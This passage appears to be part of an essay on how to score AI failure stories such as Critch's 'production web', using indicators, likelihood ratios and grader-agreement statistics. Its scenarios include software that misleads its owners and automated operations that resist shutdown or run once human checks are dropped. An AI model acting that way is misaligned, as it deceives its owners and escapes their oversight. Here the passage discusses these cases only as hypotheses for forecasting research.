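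Critch answered with the example of an automated chief executive. At first the board meets with it regularly to check that it is doing what they want. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells it to act without consulting them, perhaps after it warns that its decisions will suit them less well. Every board wishes the other boards would stop doing this, but they fail to reach an agreement. Critch thinks the software is following instructions and the failure lies in the bargaining between companies.

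Christiano replied that software that keeps its owners content while drifting from what they really want is a standard case of failed alignment, meaning that an AI does not pursue its owners' aims. He also doubted that pursuing other goals is a very large competitive disadvantage. He estimated that if the average saving rate is 99% and he saves only 95%, his share of the economy falls by about half while the economy grows 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to the saving rate, the loss is nearer a third, which strengthens his argument. Owners could then spend enough to keep people safe without falling far behind.

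Another commenter thought governments would keep the story from playing out. If AI advisers were honest, they would tell the leaders of the major powers that everyone was about to die, and a handful of governments could force a slowdown. Critch was less confident that rival powers would resist a race to the bottom.

A further comment suggested that the disagreement might depend on how much work the board's checks take. If a small team can do them in a couple of days, the software starts out only slightly misaligned, and boards drop the checks to save time. If they take a large part of the effort that went into training the software, the alignment problem was serious from the beginning.

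Automation and trade are about equally likely under competitive pressure and failed alignment, so their likelihood ratio is about 1. The removal of the checks helps separate the two explanations. If competition is the cause, boards in crowded markets should drop the checks sooner than the boards of monopolies, and a board that restores them should get honest answers but lose business. If alignment has failed, software should mislead its owners even in industries sheltered from competition, and restoring the checks may not correct it.

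Both failures could happen together, and Critch agreed with a commenter who said that removing either would make the story implausible. So this comparison alone cannot refute the production web, but it can show whether Critch's proposed remedy, reducing competition, would do much good.

### Six indicators for the production web

Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped Critch with the idea behind the post, argues in a comment as tkgilbert that market structure explains such failures better than the actions of particular firms do. He would ask whether there are monopolies or unions, and whether companies are likely to capture their regulators. An indicator based on one famous company would miss this, so each indicator needs a denominator that includes other firms or decisions.

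The grader also has to define her terms. Here a firm is "mostly automated" if software makes at least 80% of its purchasing, pricing and scheduling decisions without a person approving each one. A "large decision" commits more than 1% of annual revenue. "The group" is the set of mostly automated firms in the four sectors of claim 5. The grader has to choose these definitions and the thresholds below because Critch doesn't supply them.

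| Indicator | Numerator | Denominator | Threshold | Data source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsupervised orders (claim 1) | Firms whose software places most routine orders without approval | All firms with at least 250 employees | 25% | A new question in the U.S. Census Bureau's business survey |
| 2. Falling behind (claim 3) | Sales after three years at firms that automated little, as a share of starting sales | The same figure for similar firms that automated heavily | Below 0.9 in three of five large industries | Census survey answers linked to tax records |
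| 3. Preferred partners (claim 4) | Share of mostly automated firms' purchases that comes from other such firms | Share expected from those firms' sales in each industry | At least 2, two years running | VAT records of sales between firms, such as those held by Belgium's central bank |
| 4. Self-sufficiency (claim 5) | The group's spending on outside suppliers | The group's total spending on supplies | Below 5%, with no essential input from outside | VAT records, plus inspection of power and material supplies |
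| 5. Dropped checks (claims 3 and 9) | Large software decisions that a person reviewed before they took effect | All large decisions made by software | Share falls 20 points further in crowded markets than in sheltered ones within three years | Auditors' samples of company logs |
| 6. Failed shutdowns (claim 11) | Orders to suspend an automated operation that remain unfulfilled after 90 days because others depend on it | All such orders from owners, courts and regulators | 20% of at least 30 orders | Court and regulatory records, plus company audits |

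Indicators 1 and 5 need data that nobody routinely publishes, and a government would probably have to require the audits. VAT records exist in many countries, but the grader would have to match them with information about which firms are mostly automated. Indicator 6 excludes ordinary legal delays, since any company can appeal an order. The grader should separately record any case in which software resisted the shutdown, because that would suggest failed alignment or a takeover.

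The next table gives one grader's invented chances that each indicator will meet its threshold within ten years of becoming testable. "Gradual disempowerment" has the narrower meaning given earlier, in which no group of companies is self-sufficient.

| Indicator | Production web | AI as a tool | Takeover by one system | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsupervised orders | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
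| 2. Falling behind | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| 3. Preferred partners | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| 4. Self-sufficiency | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 5. Dropped checks | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 6. Failed shutdowns | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

Indicator 6 has a ratio of about 8 against the tool account but only 1.25 against gradual disempowerment, which also leads people to depend on systems they can't stop. If a government tried and failed to close automated companies, the grader would have strong evidence that people were losing control, but almost none about whether the story or gradual disempowerment was right. Only indicators 3 and 4 separate those two well.

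Those two indicators also overlap. If the group buys at least 95% of its supplies from its own members, its firms will almost certainly also meet the threshold for preferred partners. Meeting both thresholds therefore gives a ratio of about 10 against the tool account, the figure for self-sufficiency alone, not the 150 she would get by multiplying.

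## Keeping headlines from being fitted to the story

A grader who has chosen six indicators will still see far more headlines than VAT records. In an ordinary month, some company replaces a layer of managers with software, a regulator admits to being baffled by AI, and a start-up names a chatbot as its chief executive. Each event resembles a line in the production web story. If she collects these resemblances as she comes across them, the story will seem to be coming true in any world with a lot of AI news.

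### How matches pile up

A grader fits headlines to the story when a claim is loosely worded, there is a lot of news to choose from, she looks only for matches, and she has no rule for recording misses.

In 1949 the psychologist Bertram Forer showed that people can accept loosely worded descriptions as accurate. He gave 39 students what he said were individual personality analyses and asked them to rate the accuracy from 0 to 5. The average was 4.26, though every student had received the same text, taken largely from an astrology book. Wording can also become looser with use. Isaac Asimov observed that "1984" came to stand for government in general, and "Big Brother is watching you" for anything too big for an individual to control, meanings so broad that even a tax form would count as a match.

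The effect of a large supply is simple arithmetic. If each of 500 news items has a 1% chance of seeming to match a loosely worded claim, then

chance of at least one match = 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993

and the grader should expect about five matches. If the same is true of all twelve claims, independently, there is a 92% chance that every claim on her list gets at least one headline. News items often repeat each other, so 500 of them may describe only 100 separate events, but even then the chance of a match for a single claim is 63%. Tighter wording helps much more. If it cuts the chance per item to 1 in 10,000, the chance of any match among 500 falls to 5%.

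She learns little from a match she was almost certain to find. Suppose she has 500 independent items, and each has a 2% chance of matching if the production web story is right and a 1% chance if AI remains a tool. She would find at least one match more than 99% of the time under either account, so finding one has a likelihood ratio of about 1. But if she reads all 500 items and finds exactly ten matches, the ratio is about 7 in favor of the production web story. The extra information comes from the 490 items that did not match, which someone collecting clippings would have thrown away.

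A lenient reading can also make a poor record look good. Ray Kurzweil claimed that 86% of his predictions were correct. Dan Luu, a software engineer who read several futurists' predictions much more strictly, put Kurzweil's accuracy at 7% and complained of "optimistic 'rounding up' of facts".

### Hindsight

Even an honest grader has trouble remembering how uncertain things looked in 2021. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured this difficulty in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). He gave students a short account of an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. One group read only the account. Four other groups also read that one of the outcomes had occurred, a different one for each group.

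Students who read the account without an ending gave a British victory a probability of about 34%, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57%. Students who had read that the Gurkhas won gave that result 38%, compared with 21% in the first group. Knowing an outcome also changed which details in the account people judged relevant.

In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people who knew the outcome to answer as they would have without knowing it. They still gave the reported outcome too high a probability. In a third, he asked people who knew the outcome to guess how other students who didn't know it had answered, and they overestimated how much those students had foreseen.

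This matters because likelihood ratios are calculated from such estimates. Suppose that in 2021 a grader would have put the chance of some event at 34% under the production web story and 30% under the rival, for a ratio of 1.1. If she now remembers the first number as 57% but still remembers the second correctly, the ratio becomes 1.9 with no new evidence. Telling herself to ignore what she knows won't fix it. Paul Slovic and Fischhoff found in 1977 that making people consider how an experiment could have turned out differently reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. Where she can, the grader should use forecasts that people wrote down in 2021 instead of her own reconstruction.

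### Goodman's 137 predictions

George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* has attracted this kind of matching for decades. In *Countdown to 1984*, an article in *The Futurist*, the brain researcher David Goodman (1978) suggested that Big Brother might be right on schedule. He had been studying the novel since 1974 and eventually counted 137 predictions in it.

Goodman's best-known figure for the successes is hard to check. In *Some futurists say beware, Orwell's future is at hand*, written for the novel's fiftieth anniversary in 1999, he wrote that more than 100 of the 137 predictions had come true. He attributed the figure to David Ross, a journalist and novelist who had worked with an unnamed Orwell scholar, probably Goodman himself. In his correspondence with Jackie Jura, who runs the website Orwell Today, Goodman treats the list as his own and says he had kept it private for 32 years, apart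 from 40 items he gave a national newspaper in 1999. Even if all 40 had come true, readers could not check the other 60 or more successes. He had also rewritten each item in contemporary language, which makes it easy for the wording to drift towards the events.

Some of the matches in the 1999 article are generous. It matches Orwell's lenses in space, which focus the sun's rays on the enemy, to lasers that the United States had studied for missile defence. It matches his floating fortresses to aircraft carrier groups, which had fought across the Pacific before he wrote the book. Ross also suggested that the year-2000 computer problem might bring about the world of the novel. It didn't, and Goodman didn't mention the suggestion when he returned to the subject in 2001 and 2009.

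Goodman (2001), in *Orwell's 1984*, also moved the date. He argued that Orwell had really meant the period just after 2000 and had chosen his title to mark the centenary of the Fabian Society, a British socialist group. His evidence included a radio series, "A.D. 2000", that Orwell had presented. On this reading, the totalitarian state arrived on time and only seemed about 20 years late.

In The New American's *The 60th Anniversary of Orwell's 1984* (2009), Goodman matched the same 137 items with a new set of events: the attacks of 11 September 2001, London's security cameras and larger television sets. He also wrote that the novel's war zone, a rough quadrilateral with corners at Tangier, Brazzaville, Darwin and Hong Kong, "perfectly brackets" Iran, Iraq, Afghanistan and Pakistan. Baghdad, Tehran and Kabul fall outside it if you draw straight lines on an ordinary flat map, but inside it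 if you draw the shortest routes on a globe, because the route from Tangier to Hong Kong then curves north. Orwell didn't specify the map, so a grader could justify either verdict.

Even if Goodman is right about all his cameras, screens and weapons, they are weak evidence that the political system in the book was arriving, because cheaper electronics would have produced most of them in a democracy too. Each device has a likelihood ratio close to 1, and multiplying a hundred ratios of 1 still gives 1. Goodman's 2009 article contains better evidence. He concedes that America "still falls far short" of Stalin's system, since critics can speak, there are no purges or show trials, and people can travel within the country without visas. These few facts count heavily against totalitarian rule, but in a tally of 137 items they would hardly change the percentage.

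A predicted device can arrive but have the opposite social effect. In Orwell's novel, the ruling party promotes artificial insemination to weaken attachments between people. Times Higher Education's *1984* observes that by the real 1984, couples who could not otherwise have children were using it to start families. The physicist Richard Muller similarly argues in *Who's Afraid of 1984?* that Orwell went wrong by extrapolating from Hitler's and Stalin's use of broadcasting, because short-wave radio later brought people news that their governments wanted to suppress. Brin might reply that Orwell's warning helped to prevent the outcome, but this would not make counting devices more informative.

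### Fixing the claims and defining a miss

The first safeguard is to fix the list of claims before gathering evidence. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published 100 technology predictions for the year 2000. In a 2002 assessment by Richard Albright, a panel judged fewer than half of them to be good and timely. Nobody could improve that result by rewriting the predictions or dropping the failures, because the list had been published 35 years earlier.

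The best evidence for freezing comes from medicine. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) studied large heart-disease trials funded by the US government. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on their main measure. After 2000, when researchers had to register that measure in advance, 2 of 25 found one. Other things changed in those years, including the standard treatments new drugs had to outperform, so registration may not explain the whole drop. Nobody has run a comparable test on failure stories.

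Freezing the list works less well when the story is already old. A grader who writes her list in 2026 knows what happened in the five years after Critch published, and may unknowingly word claim 1 to fit those events. She should therefore score evidence from before the freeze separately from later evidence, and trust the later score more. If she finds a mistake in the list after freezing it, she can add a dated correction, but should report the score both with and without it.

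Next, she writes down what would count as a miss. The table of twelve claims does this for the claims themselves, but she also needs a rule for when to change verdicts she has already given. One example is a two-year scorecard, published in mid-2026, of *Situational Awareness*, an essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He predicted in 2024 that AI would be able to do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. The grader judged three of eight predictions to be on track, one wrong, two open and two too early to grade, and stated in advance what would change each verdict.

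The claim marked wrong was that open-source models would fade and secret algorithms would give the United States a lasting advantage. Open models were then about three to six months behind the best proprietary ones. The grader promised to change the verdict back to "open" if the gap grew beyond about 18 months for two successive generations of models. This is a good rule because someone other than the grader could apply it.

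It still didn't settle the argument. A commenter thought that open models were far behind and that investors obviously believed in the advantage. The grader conceded that "open source fades" and "there is no lasting advantage" are different claims. The 18-month rule deals with the first, and the row should have been split.

A larger problem is that the tally leaves out some claims. Aschenbrenner sketched AI revenue of about $100 billion a year by mid-2026, and the most generous estimate that March was about $60 billion. The grader discussed this shortfall but did not give it a verdict. Counting it as wrong would have lowered the share on track from three out of four to three out of five, among predictions judged either on track or wrong. Rules for flipping verdicts can't help with a claim that never enters the table, so the list of claims has to come first. Writing such rules in advance is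 sensible, but there is little direct evidence of how much it improves a score.

### Choosing where to look before looking

A sampling frame is the complete set of places from which the grader will take evidence. She names the datasets, periods and outlets before she searches any of them. For the production web, it might look like this:

| Source | What she takes from it | Period |
|---|---|---|
| U.S. Census Bureau's business survey | Every published result on AI use | 2027 and 2028 |
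| Belgian VAT records | All recorded sales between firms in the four sectors of claim 5 | 2027 and 2028 |
| Reuters, the Financial Times and Nikkei Asia | 500 articles drawn at random from all that mention both AI and a company's management | First week of each quarter, 2027 and 2028 |
| Court and regulatory records in three named countries | Every order to suspend an automated operation | 2027 and 2028 |

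If a friend sends her a spectacular story from some other outlet, she doesn't score it, but she can consider the outlet for next year's list of sources. She will sometimes ignore something important this way, but that is better than scoring whichever stories are shared most, since people share what is surprising.

A study of antidepressants shows what a complete frame can reveal. The US Food and Drug Administration keeps records of companies' drug-approval trials, including unpublished ones. Turner and colleagues (2008) compared 74 antidepressant trials in those records with the published versions. In the journals, 94% of the trials appeared to have succeeded, but the agency had judged only 51% of the full set positive, so even a careful reader of the journals alone would have been badly misled.

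The grader must then search equally hard for counter-evidence. If she spends an hour searching for companies that lost customers to automated rivals, she spends another hour searching for companies that dropped their AI systems and did well. She records the search terms and the number of results for both, even when a search finds nothing.

Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston tested a version of this in 1984 with people who held strong views on the death penalty. Participants read one study suggesting that it deters murder and another suggesting that it doesn't. Asking them to be as objective as possible did nothing to stop them favouring the study they agreed with. The bias largely disappeared when the researchers asked them at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. A grader can ask herself the same question about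 each headline. This checks how she judges evidence but not how hard she looks for it, so the equal hour of searching is still a reasonable precaution, though nobody has properly tested it in this setting.

### Decoys and earlier periods

The strongest check is to score a made-up story that ought to fail, using the same rules as for the production web. If it gets as many matches as the production web, the matches are uninformative.

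Shawn Carlson used decoys to test astrologers in a study published in Nature in 1985. He gave them a person's birth chart and three personality profiles, one of that person and two of other people. The astrologers expected to pick the right profile at least half the time, but they picked it about a third of the time, as they would have by guessing. Some critics have since disputed his analysis. If the astrologers had seen only the correct profile, most would presumably have found plenty in the chart to match it.

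Other researchers have used a whole book as a decoy. In 1994 three Israeli researchers reported that evenly spaced letters in the Hebrew text of Genesis spelled the names of famous rabbis unusually close to their dates of birth or death. Brendan McKay and colleagues (1999) showed how much freedom the researchers had in choosing the rabbis' names and spellings. They used similar freedom to get an equally impressive result from a Hebrew translation of *War and Peace*.

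The grader builds a decoy for the production web by keeping the setting, the number of claims and the level of detail, and changing the mechanism. For example, insurers might charge more to cover human decisions, so companies automate to keep premiums down. The automated companies then prefer suppliers with human managers, because they want someone to sue if a delivery goes wrong. The decoy has to be plausible enough that a reader who doesn't know Critch's post couldn't tell which story is the original.

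Someone else then mixes the two sets of claims and removes their labels, and a person who has read neither story matches the claims to the 500 articles. A headline such as "Bank replaces 2,000 managers with AI" will match claims from both sets. Suppose 30 articles match the production web and 25 match the decoy. If the matches are independent, chance alone would often produce a difference of about 7 (the square root of 30 + 25), so a lead of 5 is not evidence for the production web. If only 8 articles match the decoy, the lead of 22 is more than three times the difference that chance would usually produce, so it probably needs another explanation.

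The grader can also apply the rules to an earlier period, when the story could hardly have begun. *Nineteen Eighty-Four* would score well on the years before Orwell wrote it. According to The Conversation's *What Orwell's 1984 tells us about today's world*, Germany had a working videophone system in the 1930s, and Umberto Eco thought at least three-quarters of what Orwell narrates was history. For the production web, the grader could use 2011 to 2015. In 2014 a Hong Kong investment firm announced that it had given an algorithm a seat on its board, which could have counted as a match for the claim about software replacing executives. She should look at how far the later score exceeds the earlier one, using the share of articles that match rather than the number, since newspapers published far fewer articles about AI in 2014.

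Decoys and blind matching have worked well in other fields, but no published score of an AI failure story seems to use them. Using headlines from an earlier period as the comparison is easier to arrange but gives a weaker check, because the world can change for many reasons unrelated to the story.

### When a company says its AI "leads" 26% of its research

Suppose an AI company announces that its model led 26% of its AI research and development last month, up from under 1% six months earlier. It adds that people supervised the work and that its own models produced the ratings behind the figure. Newspapers report that AI now leads a quarter of the work to build its successors. A reader of the production web story will immediately think of the engineer-assistant, which upgrades the web's software.

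The headline only resembles claim 6, which concerns a group of companies that already run without outside input. No such group exists, so the claim can't be scored yet. The figure doesn't count toward indicator 1 either, even though it exceeds the 25% threshold. That indicator covers large firms whose software places most routine orders without approval, and the announcement concerns one firm, where people supervised the work that the model led.

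The announcement does bear on claim 1, that software automates most of a manager's or engineer's job, but doesn't confirm it. The reported 26% is less than half, and a model that leads a piece of work under supervision has not replaced its supervisor. The rise within six months is more interesting than the level. If the company measured both months the same way, its model took over a substantial amount of work very quickly.

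The company that sells the product also chose the categories and used its own models to rate the work. The grader can't tell from a share of the work how much of it was good, or whether the remaining 74% included the most important decisions. Research may also have human bottlenecks like those Demirer and colleagues found in software. The figure also doesn't show whether the company took customers from less automated rivals, which claim 3 requires.

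What she has observed is that the company made a statement, and she should score the statement. Say she thinks a true share this high had a 50% chance by this date under the production web and 20% under the tool account. The fact itself would have a ratio of 2.5. She then guesses that the company would publish such a figure 90% of the time if it were accurate, and would arrive at a similar one 40% of the time if the real share were much lower. The ratio for the statement is

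(0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 0.65 ÷ 0.50 = 1.3

which moves her from 20% to about 25%, where the confirmed fact would have taken her to 38%. (The probabilities are invented.)

Under the equal-effort rule, she also looks for evidence on the other side, such as Naam's argument from OpenAI's internal data. She would learn more from the company's figure if outside researchers took a random sample of the same tasks and judged who led each one, without knowing how the company's models rated it.

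## Using several graders and measuring their agreement

Two careful graders can use the same frozen claim list and the same articles and still produce different scores. A grader who works alone can't tell how much of her score comes from the evidence and how much from how she reads it. Several people and groups have graded Ray Kurzweil's predictions, and their scores show how big the difference can be.

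### Six scores for one forecaster

Kurzweil published most of these predictions in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in 1999, and the first five rows of the table concern that book. The volunteers used a five-point scale, and the table combines their "true" and "weakly true" ratings.

| Graders | What they graded | Share judged right |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, one count | 108 predictions for 2009 | 94% (102) |
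| Kurzweil, another count | 147 predictions for 2009 | 86% (127) |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 statements for 2009 | 42% of ratings |
| A second volunteer group | 171 of the same statements | 30% of ratings |
| 34 volunteers in 2020 | 105 statements for 2019 | About 24% of ratings |
| Luu | 59 predictions for various years | 7% |

Lumping and splitting explain some of the gap between the first four rows, and timing explains a little more. Kurzweil claimed 127 successes, but he called 12 of them only "essentially correct" because he expected them to come true within a few years. Armstrong was also lenient about timing, telling his volunteers to accept anything that had happened by 2011.

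Much of the rest depends on how people read ordinary words. Kurzweil predicted that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", and he marked this true because people carried phones in their shirt pockets and clipped music players to their sleeves. A stricter grader would say that a phone in a pocket is not embedded in the shirt. Kurzweil also marked true his prediction that most portable computers would lack keyboards, because he counted cameras and MP3 players as computers.

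The two volunteer groups had nearly the same instructions, but their results differ by 12 percentage points. According to *Assessing Kurzweil*, the second group could choose which statements to grade, and nobody told them to ignore neighbouring statements. This group also gave most statements only one rating, so one harsh volunteer could shift the result noticeably.

A reader's first impression from *Assessing Kurzweil* was that the second group of graders agreed fairly well on the 33 statements that got two ratings. But the graders entered second opinions in a column beside the first, so the second grader could probably see the first rating. Graders should submit their verdicts before they see anyone else's.

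Another reader wondered whether the volunteers didn't know about the products Kurzweil had in mind, and suggested showing them his arguments to see which grades changed. This would be a good test, but only about a quarter of the ratings came with comments, so it is hard to tell what the volunteers had considered. Each grader should explain every verdict in a sentence and name a source for it.

### What Luu graded

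Luu's 7% and the 86% figure are scores for different sets of predictions. Luu used a Wikipedia list that drew on several of Kurzweil's books and began with a voice-activated typewriter due by 1985. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis had cited this list as support for the 86% figure. Luu found 59 predictions he could rate and judged four of them (7%) right. Including some arguable cases raised the result to 7 out of 62, or 11%.

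Luu graded each prediction as written and counted a near miss as a miss, a rule that can change a grade. Kurzweil acknowledged that nobody could buy a translating telephone in June 2009, but defended his prediction because phone apps that translated speech appeared later that year. Luu marked a similar prediction for the early 2000s as false, and added that the technology still worked poorly when he wrote in 2022.

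### Where 34 graders disagreed

In 2020 Armstrong recruited 34 people to grade Kurzweil's statements about 2019, and they gave 3,078 ratings from 1 (true) to 5 (false). He measured disagreement on each statement by the standard deviation of its ratings, which is 0 if everyone gives the same rating and 2 if half choose 1 and half choose 5. An even spread over all five ratings gives 1.4. The average standard deviation across the 105 statements was 0.97.

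Everyone who rated them agreed that five statements were false, all about virtual reality or lifelike projections, such as phone calls that routinely included three-dimensional images. Graders disagreed most, with a standard deviation of 1.7, about a statement that computing is everywhere, so students rarely have a problem if they don't own a computer. Kurzweil's wording has two vague terms, "everywhere" and "rarely", and joins two claims with "so". The second-largest disagreement was about whether electronic devices had "fully replaced" rotating memories such as hard disks. Armstrong thought this was plainly false, but some graders evidently read "fully" more loosely.

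Graders gave the most "cannot decide" ratings to the statement that people now fully recognised the brain has many specialised regions. A reader pointed out that scientists had known this long before 1999, so it was hardly a prediction.

Graders can also make clerical mistakes. A commenter on Armstrong's call for volunteers, *Assessing Kurzweil’s 1999 predictions for 2019* (2020), bet that at least one person would read the scale backwards, taking 5 to mean true. Adding two or three statements with obvious answers would catch this mistake.

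Luu objected to how people used the totals. About 12% of the ratings were "true", but this doesn't mean that 12% of the predictions were. When he averaged the ratings for each statement, only 3 of the 105 averages rounded to "true". He is right about the difference, but averaging also has a problem, because a few dissenters pull a statement's average towards the middle. About half of all ratings were "false", yet only 32 statements, or 30%, had an average that rounded to "false". Each statement's median rating would be less sensitive to a few unusual graders.

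### Scoring difficulty

A forecaster can raise a hit rate by predicting things that everyone expects. Arb Research, a research consultancy, dealt with this by grading difficulty separately when it assessed Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein for Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy. The grades for correctness are:

- 0: unambiguously wrong
- 1: ambiguous or a near miss
- 2: unambiguously right

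Difficulty runs from 1 to 5:

- 1: already generally known
- 2: expert consensus
- 3: speculative but on trend
- 4: above trend, or oddly detailed
- 5: prescient, with no trend to go on

In Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems Fine* (2022), Asimov and Clarke got about half of their predictions right and Heinlein about 35%. Some of Heinlein's correct predictions were like the one that there would still be no time travel. He also wrote in one passage that people would probably still be looking for a cure for the common cold, and in another that people would conquer it. A grader who found only the first passage would have marked his prediction correct.

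The difficulty grade has to reflect what people knew when the author wrote, so hindsight can distort it too. Readers of *Assessing Kurzweil* argued at length over whether Kurzweil deserved credit for predicting in 1999 that China would be a powerful economic player. One thought it was obvious, since China already had the world's seventh-largest economy and was growing fast. Another replied that growth might have stalled, as Japan's had, and that anyone who found it obvious should bet on the next decade too. The second reader added that people who were wrong about China no longer link to their old articles, which makes the correct prediction look more common than it was.

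One commenter read Kurzweil's book when it came out and remembered marking in the margins which predictions seemed right. A few dozen copies marked this way would give a decent measure of how difficult the predictions were. For the production web, the grader could ask someone who hasn't followed AI news to rate the claims against surveys and forecasts from 2021.

Graders will still disagree. Arb lowered the score of one of Clarke's predictions from a 4 to a 3, but Karnofsky found it more impressive than any of the predictions that kept a 4. Arb offered readers $5 for each spreadsheet cell it changed because of their corrections, which is a cheap way to find mistakes.

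Arb's two grades are most useful when kept separate. Some people multiply them to get a "smartness" score, which gives 5 points to a near miss at difficulty 5 but only 4 to a completely correct prediction at difficulty 2. A wrong prediction gets zero whether it was a wild guess or contradicted the expert consensus. Difficulty matters only for judging the author's foresight, so a grader who wants to know whether the world is on the production web's path can leave it out.

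### Two assessments of the same story

Jonny Spicer used Arb's scale to grade Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 story "What 2026 Looks Like". These are his grades in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far*, with the totals added up correctly:

| Spicer's grade | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | All three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully correct | 7 | 5 | 7 | 19 |
| Partly correct or ambiguous | 1 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
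| Wrong | 1 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| All predictions | 9 | 10 | 16 | 35 |

On these figures, 54% of the predictions were fully correct. Spicer's own totals for the other two grades are 8 and 6 instead of 9 and 7. A commenter noticed this but gave the overall total as 37, which is also wrong. The mistake may be in the yearly figures, because 19, 8 and 6 add up to 33, the number of predictions Spicer says he recorded. His average correctness score of 1.43 doesn't match either version (the table above gives 1.34). These discrepancies don't change the general picture, but they show why a second person should check the arithmetic as well as the verdicts.

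Spicer spent about an hour on the grades and relied mostly on intuition. He changed several after hearing from Eli Lifland, who hadn't reviewed every prediction. Lifland knows the subject very well, but he co-wrote AI 2027 with Kokotajlo, so he was not an independent grader.

Kokotajlo assessed his own story in Clara Collier's interview for the magazine Asterisk, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026). He thought reality had turned out closer to the story than he expected. He and Spicer agreed that he had overestimated how quickly companies would build new chip factories, but he added that his prediction was not quantitative enough to say how wrong it was.

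Spicer and Collier seem to differ on the story's claim that in 2024 nobody would train a model substantially bigger than the previous year's. Spicer listed it among the most impressive correct predictions. Collier said that developers had trained some bigger models that year when talking to Kokotajlo, who didn't object. Whether the claim was correct presumably depends on what counts as "substantially", which the story doesn't define.

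Kokotajlo also seems to have changed his mind about the story's prediction that the internet would split along ideological lines, with separate technology for each group. Commenting on Spicer's grades in 2025, he wrote, half joking, that Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter and Donald Trump's launch of Truth Social might mean things were "basically on track". In the 2026 interview he said the prediction had failed, because many people on the left were still using Twitter. He had mentioned the same fact in 2025 but given it less weight. A reader of the interview thought Kokotajlo had been right about AI propaganda after all, if flattering chatbots and recommendation systems counted as a subtler form of it.

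Graders should regrade a few claims after several months without looking at their earlier verdicts. A grader who can't reproduce her own grades is unlikely to agree with another grader.

### Cohen's kappa

Two graders will sometimes agree by luck. If each of them marks half the claims true at random, they will give the same verdict about half the time. The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction for this in 1960, called kappa:

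kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two graders judge 40 claims:

| | Second grader: true | Second grader: not true |
|---|---|---|
| First grader: true | 15 | 5 |
| First grader: not true | 5 | 15 |

They agree on 30 of the 40, so observed agreement is 0.75. Each marks half the claims true, so the chance that both say "true" by luck is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the chance that both say "not true" is the same. Chance agreement is therefore 0.5, and

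kappa = (0.75 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.5

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The graders achieved half of the agreement that was possible beyond chance.

Kappa can be low even when graders agree on most claims, if nearly all their verdicts are the same. Say two graders both mark 35 of 40 claims "not true", both mark one "true", and split on the other four, two each way. They agree 90% of the time. But each says "not true" so often that chance alone would produce 86% agreement, so kappa is only 0.28. This will be common with failure stories, since most of their claims haven't come true yet. The graders should publish the full table of verdicts, so that readers can see whether a low kappa comes from real disagreement or from a shortage of "true" verdicts.

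The production web also has too few claims for a precise kappa. With twelve claims, a kappa of 0.5 has a 95% margin of error of roughly 0.5 in either direction, so the true agreement could be almost anything from chance to perfect. With 500 articles, the margin is about 0.08. Calculating kappa therefore makes more sense for the step in which graders match articles to claims, while disagreements about the twelve final verdicts are better discussed one by one.

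### Krippendorff's alpha

Cohen's kappa compares two people who have graded all the same items. Armstrong's first nine volunteers graded between 10 and 172 statements each, so kappa would not suit them. Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication researcher Klaus Krippendorff, allows any number of graders and missing ratings. It can also treat a 1 and a 2 as closer together than a 1 and a 5, whereas the basic form of kappa counts both pairs simply as disagreements. The formula is

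alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

If you measure disagreement by squared differences and have many ratings, this is approximately 1 minus the ratio of the average variance within a statement to the variance of all the ratings together.

The published figures for 2019 are enough for a rough estimate. The average standard deviation was 0.97, so the average variance within a statement was at least 0.97², or 0.94. Roughly 12% of ratings were 1, 12% were 2, 10% were 3, 15% were 4 and 50% were 5, which gives an overall variance of about 2.14. So

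alpha is at most about 1 − (0.94 ÷ 2.14) = 0.56

Krippendorff recommended relying on data only when alpha is at least 0.8, and drawing only tentative conclusions when it is between 0.667 and 0.8. These thresholds are conventions, and many researchers accept lower values. But an alpha of 0.56 or lower means that a single volunteer's verdict on one of Kurzweil's statements was not very reliable. The median of about 30 verdicts is much more reliable, which is a good reason to recruit many graders when the claims are vague.

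High agreement doesn't prove that the graders are right. Armstrong recruited graders mainly from the forum LessWrong, and Luu doubted that votes from one online community deserve much trust. Graders who read the same websites may share the same mistakes. The production web story should have at least one grader who favours it and at least one who favours the account in which AI remains a tool.

### What to do when agreement is low

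When graders disagree, they first need to find out why. If one of them missed evidence, the other can share it and both can grade again. If they understand a word differently, more evidence won't help, and they have to rewrite the claim. For example, two graders may disagree about whether software does "most" of a manager's job because one counts hours and the other counts decisions. They could change the claim to "Software makes more than half of the decisions that managers made in 2021", and then both grade the new version from the beginning.

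It is best to find such problems before freezing the claim list, by having everyone practise on old articles that won't count towards the score. Rewriting a claim after the freeze is riskier, because the graders have seen the evidence and may prefer the wording that suits their side. They should treat the rewrite like any other dated correction to the list.

If the graders still can't agree, they should report the claim as undecidable. Averaging their ratings would hide the disagreement, since a 1 and a 5 average to 3, the same as two "cannot decide" ratings. They should also keep undecidable claims in the total, because dropping them changes the score without any new evidence. The first volunteer group rated 42% of Kurzweil's statements true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false, so leaving out the undecided ratings would raise his score from 42% to 48%.

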